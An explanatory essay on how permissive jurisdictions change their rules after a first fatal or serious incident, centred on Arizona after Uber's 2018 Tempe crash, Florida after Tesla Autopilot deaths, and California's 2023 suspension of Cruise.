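# How permissive jurisdictions change course after the first fatal incident

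## What makes a jurisdiction permissive, and what counts as changing course

A permissive jurisdiction is a state or country that sets few conditions on testing a risky technology, usually because it wants to attract the firms that develop it. Arizona took this approach to self-driving cars in the 2010s, and other governments have tried versions of it with drones, experimental gene therapies and, more recently, artificial intelligence. After a test kills someone, the government might halt testing by the company responsible or by every company, rewrite its rules, or leave them alone. Its response in the first week may be a poor guide to its policy five years later.

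### The bargain between host and firm

Arizona's dealings with Uber illustrate the terms unusually clearly. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in California without the permit the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) demanded. Uber argued that it needed no permit because a safety driver sat in every car. After the department revoked the cars' registrations, Fortune (2016) reported that Uber loaded the same cars onto a truck for Arizona, where it already had work under way and might have moved some testing anyway.

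In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits or licenses and said it hoped more companies would follow. Governor Doug Ducey received the cars at the state Capitol. "California may not want you," he said, adding that Arizona did, according to the local television station 12 News.

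The firm mainly gains speed from such a bargain. It faces few entry conditions, which are things an operator must show or submit before testing, such as a safety plan for officials to review. It also gets political support. In Arizona, Ducey's 2015 executive order required state agencies to support self-driving tests, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Some of the support was informal. CBS News reported that emails later released by the governor's office show staff working closely with Uber as it started road tests in August 2016 without informing the public. Ducey's spokesman denied that any company had tested in secret.

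Host governments hope for investment, jobs and the prestige of being first. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, Ducey saw the 2015 order as a source of economic advantage and employment. He justified a looser order in March 2018 by the need to "remain competitive", days after California had opened its roads to cars without a safety driver. Permissiveness is a matter of degree, since California required much more of companies than Arizona did but still competed for them.

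Several of the companies testing around Phoenix were based near San Francisco. A company can truck its test fleet elsewhere, which gives it some leverage over the host jurisdiction. That leverage is weaker when many companies are testing there, because the jurisdiction can expel one and keep the rest.

### Legal forms, and who can stop a test

The legal form of each bargain largely determines who can stop a test, on what grounds, and whether the operator has a known way to resume testing.

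An **executive order** is the quickest to write, because a governor or president can issue it without the legislature. Arizona's 2015 order still required a licensed person to monitor and operate the car. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations* describes the 2018 order, which let a company run cars with nobody inside once it had sent the transport department a written statement that they met the legal requirements. The state would suspend or revoke permission if the company broke applicable law. Permission can be withdrawn just as quickly. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's tests in the same month that one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe (Korosec, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, 2018). But his letter had no restart condition, meaning a statement of what a suspended operator must show before it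 may resume (Robohub, *Arizona bans Uber self-driving cars*, 2018).

A legislature can codify such an order, turning it into a **statute**, as Arizona did in 2021. It remained easy for companies to start operating. A company that wants to run cars without a driver files a plan for dealing with the police and certifies that its vehicles meet the listed standards. The statute also set a procedure for stopping a company. Before suspending a vehicle's registration, the transport department has to gather evidence, request information from the owner, give notice and hold a hearing, which a court can then review, according to the summary in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. Companies would have had good reason to welcome these steps, because Uber had lost its permission by letter. Cities and counties may not add requirements of their own, with an exception for airports.

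With a **permit**, an agency judges the operator before the test begins and can restrict or withdraw permission afterwards. California's rules of April 2026 require manufacturers to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to operate commercially. Each phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and the operation around it are safe. If problems arise, the department can limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. It can also revoke the permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, as lawyers at Covington note on the firm's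 blog Inside Global Tech, so the department has a good deal of discretion in choosing its response.

An **exemption** excuses a particular product from a rule that still applies to others. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can let a manufacturer sell vehicles that fail to meet certain federal safety standards. eCFR's *Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* limits an exemption to three years if the firm pleads economic hardship, or to two years and 2,500 vehicles sold in any twelve months if it applies on other grounds. The agency's head ends an exemption early on finding that it no longer serves the public interest or that the firm obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person, including a victim's family, may petition for early termination. Otherwise, the exemption expires at the end of its term unless the manufacturer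 has applied for renewal in time.

**Clinical trial authorisation** in the United States is granted by default. A sponsor, usually a drug company or a research institution, applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start the trial thirty days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The agency objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that a trial may not start or continue. A division director typically makes the decision and can deliver it by telephone, with written reasons due within thirty days, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The sponsor then answers each deficiency in writing, and the agency has another thirty days to decide whether the answers suffice. A hold can come as fast as the Arizona letter did, but unlike in Arizona, both sides know in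 advance how it can be lifted.

In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes specified rules for chosen firms, for a limited time and under supervision. A **sandbox agreement** is a contract under such a programme. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the state's office for AI policy end such a contract "at any time and for any reason".

How easy it is to start an activity doesn't determine how easy it is for regulators to stop it. A sponsor can begin a US drug trial if the agency doesn't object, and the agency can halt the trial by phone. Since 2021, Arizona has combined easy entry with a slower formal process for suspension. Counting only entry conditions would miss this difference, which is the most important one immediately after a death.

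### Which incidents count

The first fatal incident is the first death attributed to the technology in a given jurisdiction. The definition uses "attributed" because the cause of a death can be hard to establish. Patients in a gene therapy trial may be gravely ill before they receive anything, and a fatal crash can involve a human safety driver, a pedestrian and a software fault. The drug regulations in the eCFR distinguish an adverse event, which is any untoward medical occurrence during use of the drug, from a suspected adverse reaction, where there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. A sponsor can report a suspected adverse reaction without admitting that its product did the harm. Governments often respond while the link is still only suspected, long before anyone has established the cause.

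Where nobody has died, the nearest equivalent is the first serious injury or near miss, and leaving these out would miss real changes of course. In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The department still declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard", and it will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

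Near misses still need their own label. A near miss leaves no victim, and so no bereaved family or homicide inquiry, which means officials face a different kind of pressure. The evidence is also biased, because a death usually enters the public record whatever the government does, while a near miss often becomes known because an official reacted. A collection of famous near misses will therefore make regulators look stricter than they are. Drug regulation keeps similar distinctions for practical reasons. Sponsors have seven days to report an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening, and fifteen for other serious and unexpected reactions. An event that would have threatened life only in a more severe form does not count as life-threatening.

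### The range of responses

Governments' responses to such incidents fall into six types.

| Response | What the government does |
|---|---|
| No change | Leaves rules and permissions as they were, even if investigators examine the incident |
| Operator suspension | Stops one company or institution and leaves the rules for everyone else unchanged |
| Programme-wide pause | Stops every operator or trial of a given kind for a time |
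| New entry conditions or monitoring | Asks for more before a test may begin, or watches tests more closely once they run |
| Closure of the legal route | Abolishes the form of permission, so that nobody can test under it |
| Codification or extension | Writes the permissive rules into statute, or opens them to new users, products or places |

Codification and extension go in the opposite direction from the restrictive responses. The table includes them because a government may well loosen its rules in the years after a death, and a scale from "nothing" to "ban" would leave that out.

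Some decisions are hard to classify. The freeway order against Waymo is a partial operator suspension, since the company's cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, but that was its own choice, so it does not count as a response by Arizona, Florida or Texas. One decision can belong in two rows. The California package that introduced the mandatory safety case also lifted the state's ban on heavy self-driving trucks, so it both tightened and liberalised the rules.

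The drama of a response is also a poor guide to how long it lasts. A pause that halts a whole field may end within weeks, while a routine reporting requirement can stay in force for decades. An assessment therefore needs to record what the government had done within days, months and years of the incident, and compare each stage with the rules in force just before the incident.

Whether a jurisdiction appears to have changed course can depend on the date chosen. In late March 2018, Arizona had just suspended Uber, but by 2021 it had put most of its permissive order into law. The official timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* lists seven measures between 2015 and 2022, including laws admitting delivery robots and small driverless vehicles, but omits Uber's suspension. The answer can also change within months.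 Waymo lost its California freeway service after similar incidents in May 2026, began restoring it in late July and lost it again in November.

Looking at a longer period makes it harder to tell whether a death led to a change, because technology improves, companies lobby and governors leave office in the meantime. A rule that appears three years after a death may be at least partly a response to it, or may be unrelated. Only the details of the case, such as what legislators cited when they voted, can help settle which.

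### Two expectations

People often expect a first death to bring a lasting crackdown. Public policy scholars use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem, and a first death is likely to be one. Officials who posed for photos with the product have to explain themselves, and critics whose worries had seemed theoretical can now point to a named victim.

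People may also judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Yet Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that passengers expect the technology to work perfectly and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. Any new rule should therefore last, because the official who repeals it will be blamed for the next death. If that is right, a company arriving some years later will find it harder to enter the market than it was before the incident.

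The rival expectation is that the jurisdiction will halt briefly and then continue as before. The reasons for the bargain remain after a death, since the host still wants the jobs and the neighbouring state is still competing for them. Suspending one operator satisfies the demand for action with little disruption to the wider programme, especially if that operator looks careless beside its competitors. There is also a principled argument for continuity. Norman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona’s Free-Market Fast Lane*, defends "permissionless innovation", the view that experiments should be legal by default and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict them. Norman compares the risks of autonomous vehicles with the 42,514 deaths in US motor vehicle crashes in 2022. On that reasoning, delay also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify the victims.

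The votes on Arizona's 2021 statute, 59 to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate, fit the second expectation well. Norman's essay is weaker evidence for it because it comes from the Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for light regulation, and its history of Arizona's rules from 2015 to 2021 does not mention the death in Tempe.

Both expectations predict a halt in the first days, so that week's headlines are not evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ later, on the terms the next operator will face when it applies to test.

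## Stopping one company and keeping the open rules: Arizona after the Uber death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, a city beside Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it as the first fatal crash of a test vehicle controlled by an automated driving system still in development.

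### Two orders and a letter

The rules in force that night came from two executive orders, which the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes. Order 2015-09, which Governor Doug Ducey signed in August 2015, called for someone inside the car or elsewhere to be able to direct its movement if necessary. It did not require the state transport department to collect applications from companies that wanted to test.

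Order 2018-04 followed on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. It required a written statement for cars with nobody inside, covering federal safety standards, registration and insurance, and the car's ability to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as coming safely to a stop, if the driving system failed. The department had no process for checking whether these statements were true. A company that kept a person in the car only had to obey the laws that apply to any vehicle. Uber filed no statement because it always had someone in the driver's seat.

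Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its locations on 19 March, the day after the crash. Tempe police then released video from the car. On 26 March Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" and suspending the company's tests throughout the state, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported, citing Reuters. Uber kept about half of its 200 self-driving cars in Arizona. Because Uber had already stopped testing, the suspension only took away its freedom to decide when to start again. Every other company could still test on the same terms as before.

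### How the car came to hit her

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with eight radars, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was driving itself around an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Street lights lit the road, and the car was doing about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit.

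The Uber car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. At the speed it was traveling, the car needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop. But when the NTSB reconstructed the data, it found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
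| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

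The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably continue along that lane. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore registered as a series of new objects, many of them apparently standing still.

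Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, and could predict a crossing elsewhere only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross in the middle of the block, and its training course for safety drivers used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers.

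The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had designed this pause, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the safety driver took control. The system did not alert the driver when the pause began.

After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely within the limits Uber had set. Those limits capped braking at 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), although police tests showed the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. Otherwise, it would not brake hard even to make the collision less severe. The car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, prepared to slow down gradually, and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

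The design left the safety driver to handle the emergency, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. Video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

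They attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had also removed some of the protection against this in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. The unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

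The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

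Volvo had an interest in that result. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, about the speed the car was going. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, the car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had found a way to run both systems together. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

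In 2017, Arizona had no one responsible for asking Uber what would happen if the safety driver stopped paying attention. A reviewer who asked might have uncovered the disabled brakes, the one-second pause and the unwatched camera.

### What Arizona could take away

Officials had no permit to revoke because Arizona had never issued one. Uber could test its cars just as any motorist can drive a roadworthy car. Because the companies had not filed applications, the state had no safety plan to judge Uber's conduct against and no record of how the other companies supervised their drivers.

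Arizona had fewer options in late March 2018 because it had no permits to which it could attach new conditions. Where companies hold permits, an agency can require all of them to put a second person in the car, for example, and let testing continue. Arizona excluded Uber with a letter, but changing how other companies tested would have required a new system of regulation, less than a month after the governor had updated the old one in the name of competitiveness.

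Several Arizona laws applied to the crash. One forbids drivers to watch video, another requires them to take due care to avoid pedestrians, and a third required Herzberg to yield to vehicles where she was crossing. These laws apply to people on the road and did not cover Uber's decisions about crew size, camera checks or braking software, where investigators found most of the company's failings.

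The state took two further steps in 2018. In May the Department of Public Safety published a protocol for how police should deal with driverless cars. Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order* reports that the March order had already called for such protocols, so this one was not a reaction to the crash. On 11 October Ducey signed Order 2018-09, which created an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research, develop infrastructure and recommend policy, under representatives of the state's commerce, transport and academic bodies. Neither step added an entry condition. In November, Biesty (2018) listed "Utilized the authorities we already had" among the lessons learned in slides on Arizona's approach.

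The median at the crash site had a brick path that looked like a place to cross, although signs prohibited crossing there. The city of Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs.

Pennsylvania, where Uber had its other main test site, reacted more strongly than Arizona did. It had no testing guidance before the crash, but its transport department published some in July 2018. Members of the task force behind the guidance told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. To get a permit, a company must explain how it trains its safety drivers and deals with fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 miles per hour, it must either put a second person in the car or give a single driver enhanced training. The process was formally voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by late 2019, and officials asked each one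 for more documents or explanations before granting a permit.

The death in Arizona led to new entry conditions in Pennsylvania rather than in Arizona. Pennsylvania officials may have found it easier to act because they had no guidance of their own to reverse. Uber was also operating on their roads.

### The NTSB's recommendations and the 2021 law

The NTSB adopted its report on 19 November 2019. It found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

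The investigators also criticised Arizona's response, noting that twenty months after the death, other developers could still test in the state exactly as Uber had. They recommended that Arizona require anyone who wants to test to submit an application that includes a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe (H-19-49). They also recommended that the state set up a group of experts to evaluate each application before it grants a permit (H-19-50).

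The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. In a letter of 11 December 2019, it asked Ducey to say within 90 days what the state had done or intended to do (NTSB, 2019). A spokesman for the governor had said that Arizona appreciated the board's work and would review the recommendations, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*.

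The legislature responded in 2021 with House Bill 2813, which passed almost unanimously and, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation, codified "much of" Order 2018-04. The operating rules are in the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, and they include little of what the investigators had asked for.

| What the NTSB recommended | 2021 law, with a licensed driver in the car | 2021 law, with no human driver |
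|---|---|---|
| An application before testing | Nothing to file | A plan for dealing with police and a written statement, neither of which needs approval |
| A plan for managing the risk of crashes | No requirement | No plan, but the company states that the car can obey traffic law and will reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails |
| A plan for inattentive safety drivers | The driver must be able to take over, but the company need not show how it keeps that person alert | Does not arise |
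| Measures to prevent crashes or reduce their severity | No requirement | Nothing beyond the statement above |
| Experts who evaluate the application before a permit | No experts and no permit | No experts and no permit |

The middle column describes Uber's situation in Tempe. If a company today put one safety driver in each car, turned off the manufacturer's automatic braking and did not review the camera recordings, it would not have to file anything more in Arizona than Uber did in 2018.

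The requirements in the right-hand column are somewhat greater, but officials have little to do with the documents once they receive them. The department may immediately order a company to stop if it has failed to submit them. If a company has submitted them and one of its vehicles then kills someone, the department has to use the slower procedure for suspending a registration.

Much of the rest of the law deals with the practical problems of running driverless cars. The automated system counts as the driver under traffic law, and the company that signed the statement can receive the ticket. After a crash that injures someone, a driverless car must stay at the scene until the company or the car has contacted the police and passed on the owner's details. A car that no human can drive does not need mirrors or windscreen wipers. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the bill covers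 its history from the 2018 order to the police protocol, but omits the Tempe crash and the recommendations.

Legislators had the NTSB's findings for more than a year before they voted. The law they passed closely follows an order the governor signed before Herzberg's death. Her death had little effect on the text, except perhaps in the formal steps for suspending a company, which may be a reaction to the way Uber lost its permission.

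Both recommendations were still open more than three years after the letter to Ducey. The board's list gave their status as "Open—Await Response" in February 2021, and the NTSB (2023) gave the same status in March 2023. A later web page, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives closing dates for two other recommendations from the Tempe investigation but none for Arizona's.

One of the closed recommendations had asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state motor vehicle officials, to tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review applications. The board closed it in December 2020 as acceptable action. The board had also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require companies to submit safety assessments and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020,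 and by February 2021 the board had rated the response unacceptable. Arizona seems to have avoided an unacceptable rating because the board was still waiting for its response.

### Where the blame settled

The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter in March 2018, so no civil court examined how the company had run its tests. A year later, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

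A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The criminal case addressed the probable cause the board had found but not the contributing causes, since prosecutors did not charge the company and the state's oversight was not on trial.

Uber's punishment was mostly commercial. In May 2018, two months after the crash, it shut its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 safety drivers. After internal and external reviews, Uber resumed road testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 under one of Pennsylvania's new permits. It limited the cars to a one-mile loop near its headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several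 seconds.

Uber told investigators in 2019 that it would need four to five years to put a full safety management system in place. But in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of the technology.

Uber closed its Arizona operation so soon that the state did not have to decide the terms for its return. The lack of a restart condition might have become a serious problem if Uber had tried to come back. The governor's letter was formally only a suspension, but in practice it became a permanent expulsion.

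### The argument over leaving the rules alone

Arizona's case for keeping its open rules depends on seeing the crash as Uber's failure rather than the programme's, and the investigation partly supports that view. Uber had removed the second crew member and ignored its own camera, and after the crash it did not follow its own drug-testing policy. The company later corrected many of these faults without an order from Arizona. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

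The state would not have had much warning from crash statistics either. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them.

It is also uncertain whether an application process would have stopped Uber. California required a permit, yet San Francisco was one of Uber's five test locations, and all of the company's Volvos ran the same software. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules make testing safer. California also required companies to report how often the system disengaged or the driver took over, but the NTSB relayed a criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

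Critics blamed the federal government as well as Arizona. Jennifer Homendy, a member of the board, saw "a major failing on the federal government's part" and on Arizona's for not regulating the tests, as quoted in FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. The advocacy group T4America argued in *"Voluntary safety assessments" for automated vehicles will result in more deaths* (2019) that the federal government's hands-off approach was unsafe, especially for people outside the car. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted the voluntary federal safety assessment, while 62 held test permits in California, so states could not rely on the federal government to examine most of these companies.

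The critics' strongest argument concerns the companies that were not in the crash. Automation complacency is a human weakness that researchers have found in air traffic control and on ships' bridges as well as in cars, and it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Any company with a single person watching a fairly reliable system faces the same danger. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

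Arizona already had a law against watching video at the wheel, but the driver broke both it and her employer's rule, and nobody noticed. Closer supervision could have caught her, but the state had no way of knowing which companies supervised their drivers. The state expelled Uber, whose weakness had already come to light, but learned nothing about the other companies by doing so.

The evidence gave Arizona reason to doubt that a permit would guarantee safety, but this is a weak reason for refusing what the board proposed. A written plan and a few experts to read it would not have been a heavy burden, and companies in Pennsylvania went through a similar process although the law didn't require it. Fear of losing the industry was perhaps more understandable in 2018 than it is now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025),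 services with a reduced or absent driver role were running by July 2025 in selected cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. California got there with a permit system, but that doesn't prove that Arizona would have kept its early lead with one, since the business was smaller and easier to move when companies were choosing where to test.

### Florida after Williston

Florida had its first death nearly two years earlier, on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a collision with a lorry near Williston. Autopilot, a different kind of automation from Uber's, can steer and keep its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* counts the crash as the first fatal one with driving automation features engaged. Investigators found that the driver had been inattentive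 and had relied too much on the system, much as they later found in Tempe.

In March 2019 a second driver using Autopilot died in Florida, in a Delray Beach crash that the NTSB called very similar to the first. Florida then loosened its law. House Bill 311, which took effect that July, allows fully autonomous vehicles to operate in the state with or without a human operator inside.

Florida's legislators had less reason than Arizona's officials to connect the deaths with their own policy, although their course looks bolder, with two deaths and no suspension. The Teslas were on general sale, and no state programme had invited them in for testing. The board directed its recommendations after Williston at manufacturers and federal agencies, and it blamed the Delray Beach crash partly on NHTSA's failure to check that such systems operate only in the conditions they were designed for. The new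 state law was about vehicles that need no human driver, so its supporters could argue that it removed the problem of inattentive drivers.

Florida is therefore weaker evidence than Arizona that a state will keep its policy after a death. But it shows that deaths involving a closely related technology need not delay a state that wants to attract the industry. Arizona was more directly connected to its own case, because the governor had personally welcomed the company whose car killed Herzberg.

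## Suspending and restoring a permit: California and China

In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. She survived, so this was not a fatal incident. California had issued a permit that it could revoke, whereas Arizona had none to revoke when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg.

Because Cruise operated under a permit, California's DMV had written grounds to stop it immediately and could set terms for its return. But the department still depended on the company to explain what its car had done.

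### What the Cruise car did

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit the woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023).

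The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly before the collision. Cruise explained in a blog post that the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mapping error kept the software from detecting this.

Cruise's staff described the second movement to officials as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition". Arizona asks companies to state that their driverless cars can reach this condition if the system fails. The Cruise car had a routine for doing so but used it at the wrong moment, so a company's statement that its cars have such a routine is weak evidence that the routine is safe.

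### What officials learned, and when

Cruise (2024) published a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to examine its dealings with officials. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They reconstructed the day after the crash almost hour by hour.

| Time on 3 October | Event | Did the dragging come up? |
|---|---|---|
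| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer messages colleagues about the crash | Yes |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | Cruise's leaders hold two meetings, which more than 100 people attend | Yes |
| 10:05 a.m. | Cruise briefs the San Francisco mayor's office | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA | No, but NHTSA receives the full video within hours |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV and the Highway Patrol | No |
| 12:05 and 12:40 p.m. | Engineers present a detailed analysis to senior leaders, including the chief executive | Yes |
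| 3:30 p.m. | Cruise briefs the city's transport, police and fire departments | Yes, once officials have watched the full video |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about the 11:30 briefing. According to the department, the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the remaining footage and received it on 13 October.

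Cruise's employees told the lawyers that they had played the full 45-second video, with its nine camera views, and had meant to let it "speak for itself". The presenter had internet trouble, so the picture may have frozen or gone blank during the dragging. Some officials reportedly had their heads in their hands after seeing the woman hit. Cruise's employees had planned to wait for questions, and when nobody asked any, they said nothing.

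The lawyers could not establish from computer records which video the department had seen, but they thought it hardly mattered, because Cruise should have described the dragging to officials in words. They concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators, and they blamed the failure on poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the crash.

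The report has obvious limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the officials who felt misled, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Still, much of what the report documents is damaging to Cruise, so it is hard to dismiss as a whitewash.

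On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a new nine-minute video that left out footage from the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the dragging. Officials asked for the nine-camera version instead. Cruise employees recalled a DMV representative saying three days later that the company had "misled" the department. A Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

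### The suspension and its two grounds

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It did not suspend the permit for testing with a safety driver, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but doing so would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran in the meantime.

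The department gave two reasons for the suspension. The car had moved with a person underneath it, which suggested that Cruise's other driverless cars might also respond dangerously after hitting someone. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its briefing, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

There is a good case that Cruise's silence mattered more. Officials knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a woman, but let the company keep operating for three weeks. The day before the suspension, a political consultant told Cruise that the department was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound".

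But the dragging, which Cruise failed to mention, was the most dangerous thing its car had done. Officials learned of the dragging and the omission at the same time, so the timing of the suspension doesn't show which one prompted it. Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that day that the department's "main concern" was the car's failure to distinguish a person from another object beneath it, and put the briefing second.

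The terms for a return also put the car first. The department asked Cruise for eight things:

- Five concerned the cars and the company's safety work, including the root cause of the crash, tests of any changes, and training.
- Two concerned disclosure. Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete footage and what it had changed to make sure it would in future.
- The last was a copy of everything Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation.

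The dragging alone was probably enough for a suspension. The regulation requires the department to suspend a testing permit immediately when necessary for public safety, and officials had reason to fear that the same software would repeat the mistake. Cruise's silence about the dragging probably ruled out a gentler outcome. On the last morning, its chief executive called the DMV's director to ask for another way to settle the matter, and a colleague planned to beg another official for one more day of talks, but by then the department had little reason to accept the company's assurances.

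### What Cruise paid for

The penalties are easier to separate, because all three government penalties were for what Cruise reported or left out.

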